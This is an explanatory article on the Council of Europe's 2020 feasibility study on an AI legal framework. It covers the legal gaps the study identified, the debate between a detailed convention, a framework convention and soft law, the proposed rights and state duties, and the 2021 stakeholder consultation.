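# The Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study on a legal framework for artificial intelligence

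## Why the study was commissioned and what gaps it found in the law

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) is a 56-page document on whether artificial intelligence needs its own international legal framework. An intergovernmental committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), adopted it on 17 December 2020. The committee concluded that existing law applied to AI but left gaps, and it recommended a binding treaty alongside non-binding instruments. Negotiations followed, and in September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. From the start, there were disputes over what legal form the rules should take and how much they should require.

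### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949. It had 47 member states in 2020 and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022. The European Union is a separate body with fewer members and much stronger powers. It can pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, including those that voted against them. The Council of Europe cannot legislate this way and works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them.

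Government delegations negotiate a treaty's text. The Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body in which foreign ministers or their deputies sit, then adopts the text and opens it for signature. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and agrees to be bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. Countries outside the Council of Europe can often join too. Convention 108, the data protection treaty of 1981, had 55 parties by November 2020, when the Council of Europe had 47 members.

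In October 2018 states agreed a protocol to modernise Convention 108, and the updated treaty is known as Convention 108+. The protocol would enter into force once every party to the old treaty had ratified it, or on 11 October 2023 if it had 38 parties by then. It was not yet in force when CAHAI finished its work, so some of the most relevant protections that the committee examined were not yet binding international law.

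These treaties also place their duties on states, so a person can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), but not a software company. States have to use national law to make companies respect human rights.

### The committee and its mandate

Several Council of Europe bodies had issued non-binding guidance on AI before CAHAI existed. The Council's commission on the efficiency of justice published an ethical charter for AI in courts in December 2018, the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on manipulative algorithms in February 2019, and the Commissioner for Human Rights recommended ten measures in May. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for developing, designing and applying AI, based on the Council's standards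 on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had until the end of 2021 to complete this work.

Under the terms of reference, which the Council of Europe (2020) reprinted in an overview of its AI work, each member state had one vote and was asked to send people "of the highest possible rank" who knew digital governance and the legal side of AI. The EU, the OECD, UNESCO and five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) could take part without voting, as could civil society groups, academics and the internet companies that had partnership agreements with the Council of Europe. The indicative budget for meetings in 2020 was €113,600, with one and a half staff posts.

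CAHAI first met in November 2019. Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that its second meeting, held online in July 2020, included about 150 experts and representatives of all 47 member states. The pandemic delayed the committee's progress report from May to September. The committee divided its work among three groups, on policy development, legal frameworks, and consultation and outreach. The policy group wrote the study, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020) shows that the text had reached version 0.5 by 11 November, five weeks before the vote.

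More than 200 people joined the online plenary of 15 to 17 December that adopted the study, according to the Council of Europe's notice *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). A Microsoft vice-president was among the opening speakers. The study then went to the ministers' deputies, who had it on their agenda for 31 March 2021.

The Committee of Ministers had asked for an examination "on the basis of broad multi-stakeholder consultations", but the study was completed before the wider public had been consulted. Its chapter titled "Main conclusions of the multi-stakeholder consultations" is a single paragraph announcing that the consultation will take place in 2021. When CAHAI identified the gaps in the law, it had heard from civil society groups and companies only in its own meetings.

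### What the committee meant by AI

Scientists had not agreed on a definition of AI, and the international organisations working on it had each written their own. CAHAI used "AI" as a blanket term for computer applications with capabilities commonly associated with human intelligence. The term covered both machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data, and older expert systems, which follow rules written by people. The committee wanted any future framework to cover automated decision-making more generally, and to take account of the organisations and people around a system as well as its code.

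Lawyers call a definition of this kind technologically neutral because it does not depend on the technique a system uses. CAHAI worried that a technically precise definition might be obsolete within a few years, and that a vague one would let each state apply the rules differently. For the study itself, the committee chose a broad definition so that it would not exclude relevant problems. It had precedents in the Council of Europe's biomedicine treaty, the Oviedo Convention, which does not define biomedicine, and in Convention 108, which defines "data processing" without mentioning algorithms.

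A broad definition of AI is useful in a search for problems but works less well in a treaty, because a state needs to know which systems its duties cover. Muller (2020) pointed out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, one of three expert reports for the committee, that a legal definition has to meet requirements that a scientific one does not. For example, it must make clear which cases it covers, and it should not need constant updating. A few CAHAI members asked for a more precise definition, which the committee left to the next stage of its work.

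### The evidence

By 2020 there were many sets of ethical principles for AI, and relying on them would have been one way to avoid a treaty, so CAHAI wanted to know what they contained. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a review by two bioethicists at ETH Zurich, covered 116 documents from government agencies, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. No principle appeared in all 116. Transparency appeared in 101, justice and fairness in 97, the avoidance of harm in 84, responsibility in 79, privacy in 74 and solidarity in only ten.

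The agreement was also weaker than those counts suggest. Ienca and Vayena's list of terms for transparency included words as broad as "communication" and "showing", and the automated part of their analysis credited a document with a theme after a single match. They found that the documents' recommendations differed sharply. Companies tended to reduce transparency to technical methods for explaining a model's output, while data protection officials wanted audits. Other documents recommended disclosure to the people affected, or a ban on conflicts of interest between AI developers and their overseers. Only 62 of the 116 documents explicitly called for the protection of human rights.

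Ienca and Vayena concluded that soft law (guidelines and codes without legal force) was useful but could not replace binding rules, and that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid such rules. CAHAI accepted this. The inference is reasonable, but the review supports only part of it. A survey of texts can show that guidelines conflict but not whether companies obey them, and Ienca and Vayena did not measure compliance.

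Mantelero (2020), in *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, examined binding treaties in four areas: data protection, health, democracy and justice. Data protection and health had dedicated treaties, Convention 108+ and the Oviedo Convention, that could supply fairly specific rules. Democracy and justice had no comprehensive equivalent, so Mantelero worked from general principles there. States had drafted all of these treaties without modern AI in mind. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, thought the principles remained valid but needed "contextualisation", which meant working out what a principle such as transparency requires of a particular kind of system in a particular setting. Four areas are a limited sample, and Mantelero called the work a starting point.

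Muller's task was to trace AI's effects on the rights in the ECHR and the European Social Charter, and on democracy and the rule of law. The report covers familiar harms, such as biased recruitment software, and others that are easier to overlook. For example, police software that predicts crime may direct suspicion at a person because of traits shared with other people, such as address, income or debts, although the law expects grounds for suspecting that individual. Muller also found a gap in the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Its definition of biometric data covers data that can identify a person, so a camera system that judges how pupils behave in class without identifying them might fall outside it.

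These reports later appeared in *Towards Regulation of AI Systems* (Ben-Israel, Cerdio and colleagues, 2020), a compilation that Japan paid for. CAHAI also surveyed its members, observers and participants, with replies up to 30 September 2020. Four member states reported laws on specific AI systems, mainly for the testing and use of autonomous cars. Two more were drafting laws, on recruitment and on automated decisions by public authorities. By contrast, thirty member states had an AI strategy or policy, often with funding to encourage research and business. Seven national strategies stressed the need to develop AI in line with ethical requirements and international human rights standards.

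### No vacuum, but gaps

CAHAI found "substantive and procedural legal gaps" but "no legal vacuum", since human rights treaties apply whatever technology a government or company uses. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a primer that the Alan Turing Institute prepared to accompany the study, states more bluntly in its summary that existing rules were inadequate and "a new legal framework is needed". The committee's milder wording matters for the later argument over legal form, because a government could accept every gap on the list and still prefer to close them one at a time.

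The first gap was that existing rights were too general. The ECHR guarantees a fair trial, but it doesn't specify what a defendant may demand when the evidence comes from an algorithm. The European Court of Human Rights normally fills in such detail case by case, but by December 2020 it had decided no case on AI systems, and CAHAI knew of none pending. The nearest was a 2019 judgment against Iceland, *Sigurður Einarsson and Others*, about the defence's access to a mass of data that prosecutors had sifted by statistical methods. CAHAI feared that without more specific provisions, judges in different countries would interpret the same right differently. It suggested spelling out a right to inspect and challenge AI-based evidence. Similarly, the right to non-discrimination could be the basis for requiring developers to look for unjust bias and reduce it throughout a system's life.

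A practice can also fall outside the general right to non-discrimination. CAHAI borrowed an example from a 2018 study for the Council of Europe by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. In the example, an online shop's software finds that people who use a certain web browser are willing to pay more, so the shop charges them €110 for an item that everyone else can buy for €100. Under discrimination law, it matters on what ground the shop treated these customers differently. Article 14 of the ECHR names grounds such as sex, race and religion, and ends with "other status". A court might try to interpret "other status" broadly enough to cover browser type, but lawyers don't usually consider browser type a protected characteristic.

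A customer might then argue indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group. The argument could succeed if most users of the browser were, say, over 65. If they have nothing in common except the browser, it fails and the shop may continue the practice.

How bad this is depends on one's view of the pricing. Shops have long charged different customers different prices, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could have found the same pattern. CAHAI was concerned that AI can create new classes of people who consistently pay more, while the system's opacity makes it very hard for them to notice. The study's footnotes mention that legislators could add grounds to the protected list or write a general clause against discrimination, which people could invoke in national courts against both public bodies and companies.

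The second gap was that few laws required the safeguards almost everyone recommended. CAHAI named human oversight, technical robustness (a system's accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack), transparency and explainability. Existing law covered some of these, but mostly for systems that processed personal data, and AI can harm people without processing any. Scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The Council of Europe study's strongest argument is probably that other rights depend on these safeguards. A rejected job applicant who cannot find out how the software ranked candidates cannot tell whether it discriminated. Muller had argued that the law should begin by requiring disclosure of AI use, because people often do not know that anyone has used AI on them.

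Even where a safeguard existed, its wording could make it ineffective. Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based "solely" on automated processing and nobody has taken their views into account. For example, a welfare office's software might recommend refusing a claim, and an official with two hundred files to clear might confirm the refusal after looking at it for half a minute. Because a person took part, the office can say that the decision was not solely automated. The claimant then loses the protection, even though the software made the decision in practice.

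CAHAI warned that a cursory review of this kind could make the right "moot", particularly when the reviewer is short of time or information or tends to trust the machine. Mantelero had made a similar point about judges, who may be free to disregard an algorithm's answer but accept it out of deference or to save effort. A court could refuse to count a rubber stamp as human involvement, but the claimant would first have to prove what happened in that half minute, and the office holds the evidence. The right is also limited to personal data, and a national law can authorise the automated decision if it includes suitable safeguards.

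Harm to society as a whole is also difficult to bring to court, because courts are designed for people who can show that someone violated their rights. If a network of fake accounts distorts the debate before an election, it harms the whole electorate, but individual voters may not have much of a case. CAHAI called the means of redress for interference with democracy or the rule of law "underdeveloped" and proposed public oversight of the systems that carry such risks, with clear duties for the people who build and use them. Even with a better procedure, the harm would be hard to prove. Muller conceded that nobody knew exactly how much personalised political advertising influences voters.

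CAHAI thought the gaps hurt developers as well. A company that does not know what the law requires may hold back a useful product, or build it and find out later that it was unlawful. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights gave this view some support when it reported, three days before the study was adopted, that people who develop and use AI are often unsure whether existing laws apply to it. Microsoft and IBM had also publicly asked for regulation. The committee further claimed that uncertainty was holding back beneficial innovation, which is plausible, but it gave no figures.

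The last gap was the lack of common rules across countries. AI products move easily across borders, and CAHAI argued that different rules in each country would weaken trust and hamper trade. Small countries had the most to gain from common rules because they depend heavily on their neighbours' decisions. A treaty could provide these rules, though the committee noted in a footnote that it would create a level playing field only if enough states signed and ratified it.

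## A new treaty, amended treaties or voluntary rules

Chapter 8 of the Council of Europe study sets out five main ways to close a gap in the law. States could add a protocol to the ECHR, update a more specialised treaty, negotiate a detailed new convention, negotiate a looser framework convention, or rely on soft law alone. CAHAI recommended a binding treaty but left open whether it should be a detailed convention or a framework convention.

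### Amending existing treaties

A protocol is a treaty that adds to an existing one. A protocol to the ECHR could create new rights concerning AI, which people could enforce at the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe draft of November 2020, citing Muller's report, lists candidates including a right to an explanation of how an AI system works, a right to refuse profiling or location tracking, and a right for elderly and disabled people to choose a human carer over a robot.

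The court might eventually find some of these rights in the existing text, for example in the right to private life. But it would have to wait for a suitable case, and critics could accuse the judges of reading too much into the convention. A protocol would avoid both problems, and CAHAI thought it would affirm governments' commitment "in the strongest possible manner".

However, the ECHR states rights in general terms, so it is a poor place for detailed rules on matters such as how a company should audit its recruitment software. And if only some members ratified a protocol, the court could hear AI complaints against those members but not the others. Between the November draft and the final text, CAHAI added that the court already had too many cases and might lack the technical knowledge to decide ones about AI.

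The best argument for updating Convention 108+ is that its parties already have data protection authorities. Governments could extend these regulators' remit to AI instead of creating new ones. The treaty also covers transparency, accountability and automated decisions to some extent. But it protects people whose personal data is processed, so it would not cover fake accounts that distort an election.

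The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the other candidate for an update, is even narrower. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Ireland objected at the plenary that adopted the study. It argued that the convention deals with offences against computer data, while AI can cause problems that are not crimes.

Timing was another argument against updating Convention 108. By November 2020 only eight parties had ratified its 2018 revision, and CAHAI doubted that the parties would soon agree to another. An update would have put the convention at the centre of AI regulation, but the representative of the committee that oversees it told the plenary that he supported a separate AI instrument.

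CAHAI also considered combining the two kinds of amendment. A protocol to the ECHR would state the principles, and updated treaties would set out detailed duties and provide for regulators. This would fix the main weakness of each, but states would have to complete several slow negotiations while companies and public authorities kept introducing AI systems.

### A detailed convention or a framework convention

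A convention usually sets out specific rights and obligations. A framework convention is equally binding, but it sets out broad principles and aims and leaves each state wide discretion over how to pursue them.

According to paragraph 135 of the study, a framework convention typically puts a general duty on states without giving rights directly to people or companies. In that case, a state must pass legislation as well as ratify the convention before anyone can invoke the rights in court.

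Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant. If a treaty gives everyone the right to know the main reasons for an automated rejection, the applicant could rely on that right before a judge in a country whose courts apply ratified treaties directly. If the treaty instead requires each state to take measures to make automated recruitment transparent, the state could do this in many ways, such as a public register, an inspection scheme or a right to an explanation, and a judge would have no basis for picking one. The applicant would have to wait for the state to pass a law, and could then rely only on what that law provided.

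Even under a detailed convention, the applicant would still face this wait in some countries, such as the United Kingdom and Ireland, where courts do not apply a treaty as domestic law until parliament has legislated. But the convention's detail would leave parliament less room to pass a weak version.

A detailed convention could protect individuals strongly and make clear to companies what the law requires, with similar rules in every country that joined. But CAHAI saw a risk that governments would find the rules too rigid and stay out, or that many would join and the rules would hold back useful research. It also thought it might be too early to write detailed obligations for AI.

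A framework convention would let states agree on principles first and add detailed protocols when they were ready. CAHAI gave two precedents. The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities leaves states to adapt its provisions to their own circumstances through laws and policies. The Oviedo Convention works in a similar way, although its title does not include "framework". States later added protocols on specific subjects, including one that bans human cloning.

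Apart from the lack of directly usable rights, the weakness of this approach is that the detailed rules may never take effect. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a government can accept the treaty's principles and decline every protocol that would make them specific. CAHAI also warned that a treaty with several protocols could become complicated and hard to comply with.

### Soft law alone

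Soft law does not have to go to 47 parliaments for ratification, so the Committee of Ministers can adopt a recommendation and revise it when the technology changes. It adopted one on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems in April 2020. National authorities can also approve codes of conduct, quality labels and certification schemes. CAHAI suggested that rating agencies could rank companies each year by how well they complied.

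The objection to soft law is that nobody can enforce it against a company or government that ignores it. CAHAI, like Ienca and Vayena, therefore saw it only as a supplement to binding rules. CAHAI also argued that the ECHR already obliges states to protect people from some abuses by private companies, and that a state cannot hand that obligation over to the companies.

Some delegates defended soft law at a meeting of CAHAI's policy group on 15 and 16 October 2020. They said that it guides national legislators and so helps to produce binding law within each country, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) of the meeting. This is plausible where a government already wants to legislate, but soft law offers little to people whose government does not.

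### The argument over the draft

Members at the same meeting disagreed about whether the study should favour one option. Some wanted it to keep all options open and objected to any mention of a binding response in the first chapter. Others answered that CAHAI needed clear guidance, which a list of options would not provide. The secretariat agreed with them and told the group to be as clear as possible about the form it preferred. The meeting report does not name the states on either side.

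By the end, the group had agreed to recommend a "binding mother convention or framework convention" combined with soft law for specific areas, a compromise between supporters of a treaty and supporters of soft law.

A week later the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, took a firmer position. It cannot make treaties, but it can send recommendations to the Committee of Ministers. The Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted on 22 October, states that soft law and self-regulation had "so far proved insufficient". The Assembly asked the ministers to support a legally binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention", that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and include means of implementation. It also wanted the instrument to address all stakeholders, whereas CAHAI's study states that either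 kind of treaty would address states.

CAHAI cited the Assembly's call in its next draft, but its own wording became more cautious. The Council of Europe draft of 13 October had spoken of the "need to base the regulatory approach to AI on a legally binding instrument". This passage was gone by 11 November. So was a proposal that companies could sign binding agreements with the Council of Europe and report every year on what they had done to make their AI respect human rights. The drafts and the final study also differ on several points that bear directly on legal form:

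| | 13 October draft | 11 November draft | Study of 17 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of legal framework in the closing recommendation | "robust" (end of chapter 8, as chapter 10 was still empty) | "robust" | "appropriate" |
| Role of a binding treaty | "should establish" the general framework | "could consolidate" common principles | "could consolidate" common principles |
| What the ministers should ask CAHAI to work on | Not yet written | Elements of "a binding legal framework" | Elements of "an appropriate legal framework", which "could include a binding legal instrument" |
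| Warning against over-prescription | In the discussion of a convention | In the discussion of a convention | Also in the closing recommendation, for any binding document |

However, CAHAI also added a defence of binding rules to the final text, saying that they would give governments and companies legal certainty while strongly protecting individuals. This defence appears in the discussion of the options, while the softer wording is in the recommendation, which mattered more because ministers would act on it.

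The December plenary helps explain the softening. The Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel, an observer, wanted a conclusion that did not promote one instrument over another. Canada shared the Dutch and Swedish concerns about the conclusions. The Dutch delegation argued that an instrument's effectiveness is separate from its legal status, and that binding law was not necessarily the best answer to AI. Germany replied that effectiveness goes together with legal certainty, and that AI therefore needed its own new legal instrument.

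The Dutch point is sound, since a binding treaty that nobody applies achieves less than a guideline that people follow, but it does not show that guidelines would work for AI. Ienca and Vayena had already told CAHAI that the existing AI guidelines agreed little on what to do.

The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel also found the analysis of legal gaps unclear and asked for a more thorough one. This was probably their better argument, because the case for any new treaty weakens if existing law covers more than CAHAI thought. Japan, another observer, urged careful consideration before any further step towards a binding instrument, while the United States supported both regulatory and non-regulatory instruments. Russia and Sweden reminded the meeting that the Committee of Ministers would make the final decision.

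The published record does not link any change of wording to a particular government, and CAHAI had circulated the text to its members before the plenary. Still, the final version gave the doubters much of what they wanted, and the committee adopted it unanimously. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) records that in February 2021 one delegation had the minutes of the December plenary amended to match the study's last paragraph.

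### The recommendation and its wager

In paragraphs 177 to 179, CAHAI recommended combining binding and non-binding instruments. "A convention or framework convention" could set out common principles for AI in every sector, and further instruments could deal with particular sectors. The treaty should take a risk-based approach, setting duties in proportion to the risk that a system poses in its context. CAHAI wanted the treaty to include "more granular provisions" based on the rights and obligations in the study. It also warned that any binding document "should not be overly prescriptive", but did not say how much detail would be too much.

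The stated reason for the warning was to keep the treaty from going out of date and to leave room for beneficial innovation. Another reason, found in chapter 8, is that governments may refuse to join a treaty that demands too much, so weaker duties may be needed to get more ratifications.

There is a good argument for loosening a treaty's terms to attract more parties. The governments most willing to ratify a strict treaty are probably those that would have passed strict laws anyway, so a strict treaty with 15 parties might change little. The EU was also about to propose its own AI regulation, which would apply in 27 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states. Much of a treaty's added value would have to come from the other 20 and from countries outside Europe, and a looser text might bring more of them in. But a government may be able to ratify a loose treaty without changing any of its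 laws, in which case its joining would add no protection.

CAHAI's own precedents give little support to the idea that a looser treaty would attract more parties. CAHAI cited Convention 108, with 55 parties, and the Budapest Convention, with 64, as successes when it made the case for a convention, the more concrete of the two forms of treaty. The Budapest Convention, for example, requires its parties to make specified acts criminal offences. CAHAI gave no number of parties for the minorities convention or the Oviedo Convention, its examples of the looser form, so the study doesn't show which form attracted more.

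The two totals also don't prove that strict treaties are popular. Convention 108 had been open for nearly 40 years and the Budapest Convention for 19, and governments benefit from joining both. A party to the Budapest Convention can get help from foreign police with electronic evidence, and Convention 108 makes it easier to send data between its parties. A treaty that mainly protects a country's own residents from their government and from companies offers governments fewer such benefits. Convention 108 also requires each party to put its principles into national law, much as a framework convention would, so its label can mislead.

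Convention 108+ fits the theory better. It requires more of states than the original convention, and only eight had ratified it after two years. But two years is a short time for ratifying a treaty, and parliaments can also be slow to ratify undemanding ones.

CAHAI acknowledged that no state has to ratify a treaty, even if it voted for the text or signed it, and that nobody can make a government hurry. This applies to framework conventions as well as detailed ones. A looser treaty would therefore certainly give less protection, but might not attract more ratifications. The stronger argument for a framework convention in 2020 was that governments did not yet agree on detailed rules and could add them later by protocol, although the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

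### The ministers' decision

The Council of Europe put the study on the agenda of a working group of the ministers' deputies for 2 March 2021. According to the Council of Europe's summary of that year's work, the deputies "took note" of it, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing its recommendations.

The foreign ministers went further at their session of 21 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), the Committee of Ministers' reply to the Parliamentary Assembly, quotes their decisions. The ministers too took note of the study and decided "to give priority to the work on an appropriate legal framework" that would be "conducive to innovation". They invited their deputies to focus on a framework that could include "a binding legal instrument of a transversal character", meaning one that applies across all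 sectors. Negotiations on it were to start by May 2022.

The wording still allowed for other outcomes, because the deputies were to do this "while examining the full range of possible options". But CAHAI had said only that a framework could include a binding instrument, whereas the ministers had now set a date for negotiating one. Germany, which had argued for a new instrument in December, chaired the Committee of Ministers until the day of the session. On 7 July the deputies adopted their reply to the Assembly, which referred it to the Hamburg decisions and did not say whether the treaty would be a convention or a framework convention.

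The Steering Committee for Human Rights, which prepares human rights standards for the ministers, proposed postponing its own work on AI until 2022 so that it could build on CAHAI's conclusions, according to a Council of Europe record of its decisions. When CAHAI's mandate ended, its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), became responsible for the negotiations. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reproduces CAI's terms of reference, under which it had to follow up the Hamburg decisions and "establish an international negotiation process".

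## What the rules should demand of states and companies

Chapter 7, about a third of the study, sets out what a treaty might require. CAHAI organised the chapter around nine principles drawn from Ienca and Vayena's review of ethics guidelines and from its own discussions. Under each principle, the chapter lists individual rights and state obligations for negotiators to consider. The table shows some of these.

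| Principle | A right it would give people | An obligation it would put on states |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | To know that they are dealing with an AI system and not a person | Reserve for humans any task that would violate dignity if a machine did it |
| Prevention of harm | To physical and mental integrity | Require systems to be secure, accurate and reliable, with testing before and during use |
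| Freedom and autonomy | To contest an AI-informed decision and have a person review it | Require human oversight suited to the risk |
| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | To equal treatment, including where several grounds of discrimination combine | Have independent auditors check publicly procured systems for discrimination before use |
| Transparency and explainability | To a meaningful explanation of how the system works | Require developers and users of AI to keep records that auditors can check |
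| Data protection and privacy | To respect for private life, including against profiling and emotion recognition | Protect people from AI-driven mass surveillance |
| Accountability and responsibility | To an effective remedy for unjust harm | Set up public oversight of systems that may break the law |
| Democracy | To free and fair elections, without deception or manipulation | Counter the use of AI for unlawful interference in elections |
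| Rule of law | To a fair trial, with a chance to examine and challenge AI-informed decisions | Keep AI from interfering with judges' power to decide |

Some of these entries largely restate the ECHR, so a government could accept them without taking on many new obligations. Others go further than existing treaties. For example, the chapter includes a right to stay out of individual profiling even when the software processes no personal data, a case that Convention 108+ does not cover.

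The chapter also tries to address cursory human review, such as an official confirming a machine's recommendation after half a minute. Reviewers must have enough time and a real ability to override the system, and they must not trust it unduly. A footnote suggests that reviewers should not know the machine's decision, where feasible. Another warns against using the reviewer as a "crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

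### Transparency in full

Suppose a welfare office refuses a claim after its software recommends refusal. The office would first have to notify the claimant promptly that AI had made or informed the decision. The word "informed" covers cases in which an official had the final say, which Convention 108+ can miss because it refers to "solely" automated decisions.

The claimant would then have a right to an explanation of how the system works, what it optimises for, what type of data it uses and how it affects the claimant's interests. The explanation would have to be understandable and useful enough for the claimant to challenge the decision. The claimant could also ask for help from a human.

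The study is less clear on whether the office must explain the system or the individual refusal. The right as listed mostly concerns the system, while paragraph 108 calls for an explanation of how decisions affecting people "are reached". A claimant who learns that the software considers income and work history may still not know which of the two led to the refusal, or whether the office had the wrong figure. CAHAI accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a system produced a particular output, and that making a system more explainable sometimes makes it less accurate. In such cases, it wanted auditors to be able to examine the system instead.

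Developers and users would have to document how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used, so that independent auditors could check how developers designed, trained and tested the system. An audit might reveal that the software wrongly refuses claims from many part-time workers, which one claimant could hardly discover alone. But it might not show what went wrong in that claimant's own case, so it only partly substitutes for an explanation.

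CAHAI also wanted to limit the burden on companies. It wrote that the technical demands of transparency "must not unreasonably restrict market opportunities", especially where risks are low, because heavy requirements could entrench the largest companies. It said trade secrets should be respected but should not automatically prevail. It was stricter about public services, where authorities should not buy a system if the supplier refuses to waive confidentiality that hinders a human rights impact assessment or its publication.

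The chapter is inconsistent about when authorities may audit private systems. Paragraph 108 requires this power when there are sound indications that a company is breaking the rules, but under the accountability obligations, authorities should "always" have it. The difference matters because an opaque system may show no sign of a breach until someone audits it.

### Risk and red lines

The study's risk-based approach would place fewer requirements on a program that recommends songs than on one that identifies faces in a crowd. It would add no rules for uses that pose no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

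Paragraph 126 lists factors for judging risk: how severe and likely the harm is, how many people and how large an area it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. States could also consider how automated and opaque the system is, which technique it uses and whether it can be tested. Even a small error rate can be serious at scale. A benefits system that wrongly refuses 0.1% of five million claims harms 5,000 people. CAHAI also asked whether using AI would be riskier than not using it, which matters if the officials it replaces make more mistakes than it does.

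The study does not weight the factors or set a threshold for high risk. This leaves room for judgement about new uses, but two governments could apply the same list to the same system and reach different conclusions. One might stress that few people are affected, while the other might stress that the harm is permanent.

CAHAI considered red lines, meaning a ban or a moratorium, for some uses of AI. Under paragraph 43, states should consider further restrictions when a use poses "significant" or unknown risks that existing law cannot adequately reduce, and a ban or moratorium "where essential". The uses considered for red lines were remote biometric recognition and other tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring, and AI that covertly manipulates individuals. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics, for example to decide how the authorities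 treat them.

CAHAI argued that countries should agree on red lines together, because a country that bans a use of AI alone may worry about losing business to countries that allow it. Even the uses proposed for a ban could be allowed in exceptional cases. A law would have to provide specifically for the use, and the use would have to be necessary in a democratic society, proportionate to a legitimate aim, and limited to a controlled environment and, if applicable, a set period.

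These conditions weaken the red lines considerably. Article 8 of the ECHR already requires public authorities to have a legal basis for interfering with private life and to show that the interference is necessary. For a police force that wants to scan faces at a railway station, a red line would mainly add the controlled setting, the possible time limit and a presumption against the practice. It could change more for companies, since the ECHR does not bind them directly. The study's section on privacy is firmer in principle, stating that AI-driven mass surveillance is incompatible with Council of Europe standards, but it proposes the same conditional remedy.

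The study allows exceptions to rights for national security and public safety if they have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society. For example, an intelligence service might not have to tell people that AI had informed a decision about them. But the study does not propose excluding national security from the rules altogether, so the service would still have to justify departing from them.

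### How the duties would reach companies

Because a treaty would bind only states, almost every demand on companies in the study begins with a phrase such as "Member States should require". National regulators and courts would enforce the resulting laws against developers and the organisations that use their systems. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. CAHAI wrote that a legal structure requiring companies to comply "may be appropriate", especially where their interests differ from those of individuals.

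Governments can also impose requirements through purchasing contracts, since they buy many AI systems from companies. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply, but it does not affect companies that sell only to private customers.

The study is more cautious about liability, or who pays when AI causes damage. CAHAI noted disagreement over whether AI needed its own liability rules. The Council of Europe's product liability convention, which had never entered into force, covers movable goods but not software on its own, and CAHAI suggested clarifying that software can count as a product. CAHAI acknowledged that the opacity of AI systems can make it hard for victims to prove their case, but thought existing rules on who must prove what could generally produce reasonable results.

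If the ministers decided to include liability, CAHAI wanted people harmed by AI at any stage of a system's life to have the same protection as people harmed by older technologies. Companies could settle liability among themselves by contract. The rules would also need to cover cross-border cases, such as when a company in one country uses software from a second and harms a person in a third. Elsewhere, the study says that claimants must have access to relevant information held by the defendant. This access would probably help them more than a general promise of equal protection.

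Chapter 9 describes five tools for checking compliance:

- **Human rights due diligence**, including impact assessments: a company looks for possible harm to rights, acts on what it finds and reports on the results.
- **Certification and quality labels**: a recognised body approves a system or an organisation for a limited period. Certification could be voluntary for low-risk systems and mandatory for riskier ones.
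- **Audits**: independent experts examine a system regularly throughout its life.
- **Regulatory sandboxes**: a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and with safeguards.
- **Continuous automated monitoring**: other software watches a system as it runs and checks that it keeps to the rules.

CAHAI wanted independent parties to conduct or oversee such checks, and did not want companies to use a certificate to avoid liability. But it left each state to decide which tools to make mandatory. This lets countries build on the regulators they already have, but a company could face compulsory audits in one country and only a voluntary label in another, even though CAHAI had complained about differing national rules.

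### The 2021 consultation

CAHAI consulted outside organisations on many of these proposals between 30 March and 9 May 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, it sought the views of representative institutions, not individuals, and the questionnaire should take at most 90 minutes. CAHAI's own members, observers and participants were the starting point for invitations, according to the Council of Europe's action plan slides, *CAHAI Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*.

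The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counted 260 replies, of which 234 came from Europe. Civil society sent 31% of them, government and public administration 28%, academia 20%, business 19% and the internet technical community under 2%.

The questionnaire had no question about whether respondents preferred a convention, a framework convention or amendments to existing treaties. The analysis states that 74% supported a legally binding instrument, but this figure comes from a question about whether existing binding and non-binding instruments were sufficient. Someone who answered no might have wanted a treaty, EU legislation or better guidelines.

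Three questions about risk give better evidence. They asked how to treat systems that posed different levels of risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law:

| Risk | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 29% | 11% | 52% | 5% |
| High impact, low probability | 7% | 13% | 61% | 13% |
| Low impact, high probability | 4% | 5% | 58% | 28% |

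The respondents strongly supported binding rules, though "binding law" could mean national law as well as a treaty. CAHAI did not ask about systems with a low impact and a low probability of harm. According to the analysis, self-regulation would probably have had more support for those systems.

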